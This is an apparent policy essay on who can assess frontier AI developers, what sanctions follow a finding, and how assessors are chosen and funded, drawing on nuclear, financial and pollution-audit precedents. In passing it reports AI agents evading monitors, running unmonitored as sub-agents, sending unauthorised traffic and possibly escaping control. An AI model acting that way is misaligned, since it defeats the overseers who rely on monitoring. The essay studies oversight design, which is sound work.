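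Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it loosens. The EU Code relies on developers to write acceptance criteria, and in December 2025 they had barely begun to do so. An assessor judging whether a developer's remaining risk was acceptable would have found almost no criteria in the developer's framework and would have had to set the tolerance itself.

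## The power to impose sanctions or stop work

Suppose the assessor has told the invented company that the remaining risk is too high, because its monitors miss 30% of staged misbehaviour, and the managers disagree. The matter could end with an email that nobody answers or with a court order to switch the agents off. The table lists the possible consequences, roughly in order of how much authority it takes to impose them:

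| Consequence | Who could bring it about in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private notice to the staff concerned | Any assessor with access |
| Escalation to a senior safety officer | An assessor, if the developer has named such a person |
| Escalation to the board | An assessor can report, but only the directors can act |
| Escalation to government | An assessor whose contract or whistleblowing rights allow it |
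| Public censure | Assessors with publication rights, such as METR, subject to redactions |
| Loss of a certificate | Verifiers in Connecticut's pilot, once the state approves them; no frontier developer needs a safety certificate to operate |
| Loss of legal protection | Courts, which decide how much a certificate is worth; Ball's liability shield is only a proposal |
| Fine | The European Commission; attorneys general in some American states, through the courts |
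| Order to pause or withdraw a model | The developer's own leaders; the European Commission, for models on the EU market; the US government, through export controls |

The order of these consequences shows where a private assessor's authority ends. An assessor can inform people, embarrass a company and, in Connecticut, refuse it a certificate, but only governments and the developers themselves can impose fines or stop work. The order doesn't rank the consequences by severity, since a damning report may harm a company more than a small fine.

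### Passing a finding upwards

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of handling a serious finding. The simplest is to have no formal procedure, which seems to have been the arrangement when a METR employee tested Anthropic's monitors in March 2026. This worked well for at least one flaw, a bug that left sub-agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed less than 24 hours after METR found it. But METR's report describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a flaw, and Anthropic was unlikely to refuse a quick repair after asking for the test itself.

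Alternatively, the developer can name a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and answer for the response. This stops a finding from staying with the team whose work it criticises. But the officer may want to play down bad news, or may lack the standing to delay a profitable release.

An assessor could also raise the matter with an oversight body above the officer, such as the board or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In exceptional cases, such as a likely breach of the law or imminent danger, it could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Charnock and colleagues propose combining these routes, starting with the officer and going further only if the response is inadequate. They concede that developers may refuse voluntary assessments that could end with a report to the government.

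Charnock and colleagues say the oversight body must be independent enough and have the authority to compel action. A board has that authority because its directors can overrule the chief executive. It is less clear whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they also suggest as a recipient, has it. The Trust elects some directors and can request outside reviews, but these powers fall short of being able to halt a training run.

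Government bodies can fail the condition too. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has no recourse if a developer stops cooperating, and nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access to an unreleased model. An assessor that reported its finding to the institute would inform the state without obliging anyone to act.

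Each step also takes time. In the earlier version of the monitoring case, sub-agents ran 20,000 sessions that nobody monitored. If this happened over 90 days, and the safety officer, the board and a regulator each had a week to respond, sub-agents would run about 4,700 more unmonitored sessions before the regulator had to answer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a time limit for every step. Even with time limits, an assessor on a short contract may have left before it can check whether the company fixed anything.

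### Why a regulator needs small penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator with the power to shut a company down needs other powers too. A regulator whose only penalty is drastic will find that penalty politically and morally hard to use, except in the very worst cases. Companies know this, so they can safely ignore the regulator in all other cases.

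A small fine can deter the company more than a shutdown if the company thinks the fine is much more likely. Suppose the company saves $10 million by leaving its monitors as they are. A shutdown would cost it $2 billion, but the company thinks the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 1,000. The expected penalty is then $2 million, so the company does better to leave the monitors as they are. If the regulator could instead impose a $15 million fine, less than 1% of the cost of a shutdown, and the company thought this 80% likely, the expected penalty would be $12 million and the company would do better to fix the monitors.

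Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a pyramid of penalties. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator normally starts at the base, moves up if the company resists, and moves back down once it complies. Most disputes should end near the base, because both sides know which penalty comes next. The regulator needs the most severe penalties for the same reason. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, a warning has little force if the recipient knows that an order will never follow.

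A regulator may leave its strongest power unused. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA afterwards asked for better tools, including a mid-level sanction it lacked, the power to fine banks.

A government without graduated powers may also overreact. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a security vulnerability. An Institute for Law & AI commentary says this amounted in practice to ordering Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and that whether it was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability's severity you believe. The restrictions cut off access to two models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI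 bill would let Washington block?* Export controls were not designed for this purpose, and a regulator with a fuller set of tools could perhaps have ordered Anthropic to fix the vulnerability by a certain date.

Climbing the pyramid takes time, which is a weakness when regulating AI. A factory inspector can start with a letter and return a month later, but AI agents that break into another company's systems may have finished by then. A regulator of frontier developers would therefore need to be able to start near the top when harm would be fast or irreversible, and should specify those cases in advance.

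### Inspectors, governors and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps investigation well away from punishment. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Under the agency's statute, a case of non-compliance moves through several hands:

1. The inspectors report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
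2. The Board decides whether the country has failed to comply. If so, it calls on the country to put matters right and reports the case to the UN Security Council.
3. The Council decides what to do. It can impose sanctions that all countries must apply, if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision.

The agency's own penalties are mild compared with what the Council can do. The Board can withdraw technical assistance, and the General Conference of all member countries can suspend a country's membership rights if the Board recommends it.

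Iran's case shows both a benefit and a drawback of this design. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak that Iran had not declared. In November 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other work for 18 years and had breached its obligations. The IAEA's Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it based the finding on the breaches in the 2003 report. It referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, 37 months after ElBaradei's report.

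Keeping inspection separate from punishment protected the evidence. ElBaradei's 2003 report embarrassed Iran, but it also said there was so far no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme, a conclusion American officials dismissed as impossible to believe. He could report both conclusions because he was not deciding whether to punish anyone. Governments that disagreed about punishment could also work from the same account of the facts. Russia and China abstained when the Board made its finding in 2005, but voted a few months later to send the case to the Council. If the inspectors had imposed sanctions themselves, any government that opposed them would have had a reason to attack the evidence.

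The separation delayed sanctions. Some of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for much of that time. But Iran then resumed enrichment, and in April 2006, eight months before the first sanctions, it announced that it had enriched uranium. The separation also did not fully protect the inspectors. After the February vote, Iran stopped applying an additional agreement that had given them wider access, so they lost that access because of a decision others had made.

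In an AI version of this system, an assessor would report that the monitors miss 30% of misbehaviour, a regulator would rule on the finding, and a court or senior official would impose the penalty. This would suit an assessor like METR, whose reports are useful only if people with different views about AI can trust them. But AI developers change their models within months. A regulator that took 22 months to rule on established facts, as the IAEA's Board did, would be ruling on models no longer in use. Separating these roles would therefore require deadlines, and probably a temporary stop while the regulator decided.

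### Europe and Connecticut

The European Commission has a nearly full range of escalating powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requiring anything. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules or refusing it access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

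The Commission has had these powers to fine only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how readily it will use them. Its strongest remedies also concern the market, and withdrawing a model from sale would do little about agents that a company runs only on its own computers. The summer's incidents took place in testing and internal use.

Connecticut relies on a much weaker consequence. A law passed in May 2026 set up a voluntary pilot in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations to assess AI systems against state standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the certificate would help the company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

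The value of such a certificate depends on how much it would sway a court. If a company faces claims of $50 million and the certificate cuts its chance of losing from 60% to 45%, the certificate is worth $7.5 million. To keep it, a company would fix problems that are cheap to fix, but wouldn't delay a model worth hundreds of millions. Still, Connecticut's law gives the verifier a power of its own, which few other laws do, and leaves the final decision to a judge. If the verifier was careless, a person injured by the system can still try to prove that it was unsafe.

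### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed how the government should regulate them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the US Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail.

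Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, as options for policymakers. A government agency could act on any of four violations:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a deployed model, even with its safeguards working.

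The remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent overreach, the agency might have to seek these remedies in court, and it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

That last restriction would make the evaluator surprisingly powerful. If the agency can't rely on its own judgement and the developer reports that the risk is low, the agency could act on the danger itself only if the evaluator found significant risk. The evaluator couldn't order a stop, but it could prevent one by not reporting such a finding. Under the violation for lack of time, an agency could also have treated SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model as grounds to act.

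By October, Anthropic was circulating a narrower bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

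| | Grounds for action | Who decides | Assessor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Broken duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission, subject to the EU courts | Gathers evidence, sometimes for the Commission |
| Connecticut's pilot | A lawsuit against the company | The court | Grants or refuses a certificate that counts as evidence |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A government agency, possibly through a court | Can give the agency grounds to act |
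| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Must report an imminent risk |

The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers, which are similar to those in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to The News International. The assessor in the monitoring case estimated a 3.6% chance of disaster over the period. That is a serious risk, but a judge could easily find it not imminent. Danger may also become clear only in hindsight. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

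Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, was harsher. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. With the June export controls, the government used an existing power to force a withdrawal, without involving a judge and apparently without having to show an imminent catastrophe. If the draft's ban on suspensions by other officials covered export controls, the government could no longer do this. That would also protect developers from arbitrary orders, so the draft's appeal depends partly on how much you trust the administration of the day. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending deployment, according to Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*.

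The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should do this only if federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft's test of imminent risk seems weaker than the framework's test of significant risk. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 20 October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the draft.

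### Should an assessor have a veto?

None of these arrangements lets the assessor stop a developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each developer that could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. A named person who does not report to the chief executive would hold this power. American constitutional law limits a legislature's ability to give such power to a private body, but a developer could grant it by contract.

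The most obvious argument for a veto is speed. An assessor on site can see an agent leaving its test environment and act within minutes, while a regulator would first need someone to explain what had happened. A veto would also give weight to the assessor's milder requests, as the sanctions at the top of the pyramid do for a regulator, and it would make the developer's safety promises harder to abandon under competitive pressure. The events at OpenAI only partly support the argument about speed. In the two months before the July audit, a veto would not have helped, because nobody had understood the warning signs.

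A veto would also stop safe training runs, probably more often than it prevented disasters. Suppose an assessor reviews 1,000 runs, of which 20 are dangerous, and stops 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. It would make 18 justified stops and 98 mistaken ones. About 84% of its stops would be mistakes, and developers would understandably come to resent the veto.

The veto could still be worth having. Suppose each dangerous run has a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, and a two-week stop costs $50 million and gives the developer enough time to remove the danger. The 116 stops would cost $5.8 billion and prevent expected losses of $9 billion. If each stop lasted two months and cost $200 million, the total would be $23.2 billion and the veto would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they give some reason to keep an assessor's power to stop work brief.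 Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a quick appeal and clear rules on the evidence required. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act, since regulators often fail by never using a power they hold.

The assessor's lack of accountability is harder to fix. Nobody elected it, and it could not pay for its errors. METR's $71 million in commitments would barely cover one mistaken two-week stop at the cost assumed above. An assessor that had wrongly halted a run might also hesitate to admit it. But a developer's managers can impose much larger losses on the public by failing to stop. Giving a public body the power to extend a stop would answer much of the objection about accountability, because the assessor's own decision would expire within days.

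The strongest argument against a veto may be that it would discourage candour. An engineer who mentions a worrying result to METR today risks an awkward report. If METR could halt the project, the engineer would also be risking the team's work, and might keep quiet. Air safety offers some support for separating investigation from the power to impose sanctions. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and American law keeps its conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will talk to investigators. Bank examiners, however, can get information even from banks that fear them, because the law requires banks to provide it. The worry about candour is therefore much stronger while developers give assessors access voluntarily.

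A voluntary veto may also fail when it matters most. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. They propose that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that no company slows down alone. They see a contract as a way to gain experience until there is a law. As a precedent, they cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed, long before the law required supervision.

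### A body that can expose but not stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a separate body with no power over anyone's work. It would have five to seven named members, none from a company that it judges. It would ask each developer who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An acceptable answer would name a responsible person, give a date, include something measurable, and either describe a stop that somebody had used or tested or admit that nobody had done so. The body would publish each answer, its reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and a list of companies that had not replied. It would issue no ratings or certificates, and it would dissolve after two years if nobody took part.

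One of the paper's models for the new body is Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound. The judges can't stop the law, but a government that ignores them must do so publicly. The comparison slightly overstates the new body's influence, because a government that ignores its judges must still answer to parliament and voters, while a developer that ignores a poor review may not have to answer to anyone. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

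The body would be quick to set up, and its mistakes would do limited damage. But it would judge who was responsible, not whether the system was safe. The invented company could reply that its head of safety has had the power to stop any agent since March, has reviewed 40 requests to do so, and has never used or tested the power. That answer would meet the paper's standard, even though the company's monitors would still miss 30% of misbehaviour.

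## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Suppose the invented company gives its assessor a one-year contract and every power discussed so far, including a veto over training runs. In October, the assessor halts a run because the monitors miss 30% of staged misbehaviour. In January, the company hires a different assessor with the same powers. The new assessor knows that the company replaced its predecessor after the halt, so it may be less willing to halt a run itself.

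A developer rarely needs to pressure an assessor openly, because an assessor that wants to keep a client can guess what the client would like to read. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the assessors that started work at the two companies in the autumn of 2026, and the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act leave the choice to developers. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still reward a mild report by hiring the assessor again the next year.

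### How collusion pays

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal hires a supervisor to find out something about an agent. For AI, the principal could be a state acting for the public, the supervisor an assessor, and the agent a developer. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent would rather hide. It can't forge proof, but it can withhold it, and the agent may pay it to do so. The principal can't see such deals, so banning them achieves little on its own.

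The principal can make the deal unprofitable by offering the supervisor more for the proof than the agent would pay to hide it. If the company saves $10 million by leaving its monitors as they are, it would pay the supervisor up to $10 million to stay silent, so the reward for reporting has to be at least that large. The principal can also reduce what the agent gains by hiding the proof. Both remedies are costly, so the possibility of collusion makes a supervisor less useful even if nobody colludes.

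The prospect of future fees can give an assessor a reason to write a false report, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an assessor expects $3 million in future fees from a developer if it writes a favourable report, and nothing otherwise. If the report is false, the assessor has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and penalised, but it keeps the fees either way. On average, it would then lose a tenth of the penalty, so it does better financially by being honest only if the penalty is more than $30 million.

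Random assignment removes most of the $3 million. If a lottery decides who assesses the developer next year, a mild report does nothing to win the job. The developer may still have other favours to offer, such as consulting work. Suppose these are worth $300,000:

| Arrangement | What the assessor gains from a false report | Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses | $3 million | 10% | $30 million |
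| Developer chooses, with frequent re-checks | $3 million | 50% | $6 million |
| Random assignment | $300,000 | 10% | $3 million |
| Random assignment, with frequent re-checks | $300,000 | 50% | $600,000 |

The assessor also has to be able to pay the penalty. An assessor with only $5 million can't pay $30 million, even if the law requires it. If the developer chooses the assessor and the assessor can lose at most $5 million, someone would have to discover more than 60% of false reports to keep the assessor honest.

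This arithmetic assumes that assessors care only about money, which is unfair to most people in the field. But even if every assessor gives a sincere opinion, a developer with several to choose from can keep hiring the ones whose opinions are mildest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested several of these remedies in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a different system for two years:

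- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- A second team went back to some of the plants, again at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't just come from hiring better people.

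Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, so plants had reason to pollute less when auditors reported honestly. An honest report on an AI developer would have less effect where no regulator has comparable powers.

This is probably the best evidence we have on who should choose and pay an assessor. But Duflo and colleagues tested the changes mostly as a package, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks. Pollution readings are also easier to re-check, because a second team can put its own instrument in the same chimney. In the monitoring case, a second team could recount the sessions, but it would have more trouble checking an opinion that the remaining risk is low.

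As a partial solution, Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories and slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. For instance, someone could plant 50 unmonitored sub-agent sessions in the company's records and see how many the assessor reported. This would test whether the assessor looks carefully and reports what it finds, but not whether it judges the risk well.

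### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities needed a rating agency to certify that the securities were safe. The banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency refused to give a AAA rating, the top grade, they could hire another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US Congress, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

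Plenty of people without a fee at stake also misjudged the housing market, so the wrong ratings don't prove that the agencies were lenient to win business. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) provides more direct evidence from corporate bonds, a market in which a third agency, Fitch, had taken share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch competed harder, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

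Standard & Poor's did not settle claims over its pre-crisis ratings until 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion, and it remained in business. An agency that had been strict in 2006 would have lost customers that year. Penalties for AI assessors could take even longer to arrive, because a lenient assessor might work for decades before one of its clients caused a disaster, whereas mortgage securities failed in large numbers within a few years.

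In 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, so that banks could no longer choose them. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and act on it if appropriate, and banks still choose their rating agencies.

### Would private verifiers compete to be lenient?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the independent policy analyst Scholl argues against proposals for competing IVOs, using the rating agencies as his main example. He expects IVOs to require only the minimum the government allows and to compete on speed and cost, because "anything else is bad business". He also doubts that customers will prefer strict verifiers. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet a strict fire code, but some buyers of AI might take light verification as a sign that the developer had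 concentrated on useful features, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the buyer.

Scholl doesn't expect fines to solve the problem either. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm because so few would be left. They would hesitate even more to destroy an AI assessor, because developers would still need someone to assess them.

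Supporters of IVOs have several replies. A handout for the Minnesota House describes certification as a way for the safest and most accountable AI systems to rise to the top, which assumes that buyers will care. Dean Ball relies on developers' fear that they will lose their legal protection if their verifier loses its licence. That fear discourages leniency only if the government is likely to notice it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to an independent crash test, as opposed to an audit of whether the developer kept its word. Crash tests are hard to fudge because every car hits the same barrier at the same speed. If each testing firm could choose its own barrier, carmakers would look for the firm with the softest one.

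Scholl thinks that random assignment would remove both the pressure to please clients and the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. I think this is too pessimistic, because assessors could still compete for the approval of whoever assigns the work. They would do so under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, where the results of quality reviews influence future assignments. An assessor with a better way to find unmonitored sub-agents would then get more work. Assignment would no longer be purely random, since it would have to favour assessors with good records, but pleasing a developer still wouldn't bring an assessor more work.

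*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to examine how a government should reward private regulators. In its model, companies and regulators gradually copy whichever of their peers are doing best. The paper warns against "bounty incentives", which pay a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn to behave safely when a regulator is vigilant, so a vigilant regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then stop investing in vigilance, and companies return to unsafe behaviour.

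For example, suppose careful inspection costs a regulator $1 million a year and each catch earns it $4 million. If careful inspection makes every client behave, the regulator catches no one and loses $1 million a year. Bova and colleagues instead propose paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is $2 million a year, a careful regulator profits by $1 million. A careless one saves the cost of inspection but risks losing the $2 million, so careful inspection is more profitable if the government has more than a 50% chance of detecting carelessness.

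Bova and colleagues' conclusion comes from a model, not data, but it fits the Gujarat experiment, where auditors received a fixed fee and someone checked their work. It also points to a limit of Tirole's reward for reporting bad news, which is safe in his model because the supervisor can't forge proof. An AI assessor can exaggerate a risk that nobody can measure precisely without forging anything, so a large reward for bad news could produce false alarms. Kalkar and colleagues rule out extra pay both for favourable results and for finding more failures.

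### Living on donations

METR avoids the problem of fees because, according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR says that donations pay for its work and that it has not accepted any funding from AI companies. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

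METR's rule on donations from AI lab employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, along with the free model access that labs provide.

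METR still depends on that free access. It uses a lot of free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for using their models) in its research and evaluations. If Anthropic ended its access, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose data it can't get elsewhere and much of its influence. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of its four-company pilot, including the option it gave them to leave silently.

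Donors can also influence an assessor, perhaps in the opposite direction. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that some of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. Critics could suspect METR of being too friendly to Anthropic or too alarmed about AI, but neither suspicion shows that a particular report is wrong. In each assessment, METR tries to disclose the conflicts it couldn't remove.

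By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate, so that evaluators can become an established industry. It refuses any work where payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still has a financial incentive to please clients who might hire it again.

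Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations have paid for METR so far, but they would be an unreliable source of funding for compulsory assessments of every large developer, because donors can stop giving.

### A common fund

Developers could pay for assessments through a shared fund instead of choosing and paying assessors themselves. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to such a fund. At the time, this came to $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compared to the audit fees of large American corporations. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would switch to assessing a different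 company after a set period.

Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make contributions compulsory. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Each developer pays a fee in advance, based on how much assessment its models are likely to need.
2. A fund administrator, in whose governance neither developers nor assessors have a role, invites licensed assessors to submit plans for the work.
3. A committee checks each plan for competence, security and conflicts of interest, and compares costs only among the plans that pass. Where several assessors qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
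4. The developer can object that the chosen assessor has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't name a replacement.
5. The assessor receives its money as it completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report.

The fund would keep a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto that work. Assessors also couldn't sell a developer advice on fixing the problems they found. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other services. Even if a lottery had assigned the audit, Enron would still have decided who received more than half of that money.

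An assessor's independence depends heavily on whether contributions to its funding are compulsory. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it can't revoke, which initially received $130 million over six years. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board needs Meta to keep topping up the trust, as Meta did in May 2026. A voluntary AI fund with six equal contributors would get about 17% of its income from each, so it would find it hard to risk displeasing any of them.

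Randomly assigning assessors is also harder in a small field. If only two organisations can investigate how agents evade monitoring, a developer knows roughly whom it will get. Rotation has a drawback too, since outsiders take time to understand a company, as METR's repeated visits to OpenAI showed. Limiting each assessor to two or three years might be a reasonable compromise. The fund also can't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company, which probably pays much better.

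Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a simpler arrangement. It can require that an outside expert, known as a skilled person, review a financial firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. A government could likewise have AI developers pay for their reviews without a fund, but always appoint the expert itself.

### Let the insurer choose

The Institute for Law & AI published an essay that proposes replacing verifiers chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would have to pay the claims from its own capital, whereas a verifier may please its client by being too lenient.

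Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. A LawAI blog post explains that lower risk lets an insurer cut its premiums and attract more customers, and that once it has sold a policy, it benefits from every loss the customer avoids. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which spread fire-prevention practices and encouraged people to build in brick.

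In the earlier example, better monitors cost $20 million and reduce the expected loss from a $5 billion disaster by $120 million. An insurer that covered the whole loss could offer a discount of up to $120 million, so the company would buy the monitors. But insurers normally limit what they will pay. If the policy covered only the first $500 million, the monitors would reduce the insurer's expected loss by only $12 million, and it could not offer a discount large enough to cover their cost. Compulsory insurance therefore does least to encourage precautions against the largest disasters, which are what worry people most about frontier AI.

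American nuclear operators partly avoid this problem. They must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar arrangement for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

Insurers would also need to know what they were insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether their claimed controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked the means of verification they needed to get customers to reduce their risks, as well as to price those risks. Insurers would therefore still need assessors, and insurance is mainly a different way to choose them. An insurer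 that hired METR or Apollo would at least want an accurate answer, but if it were competing for customers, it might still neglect a risk that was unlikely to materialise for years.

### Government assessors

A public body that does the assessing itself has no contract to lose. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI seems to have all of these features. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could review governance and security, and test models from the outside.

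One study estimated that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The study describes how other industries divide the work but does not measure which division works best, so it is only weak evidence that following its recommendation would make AI safer.

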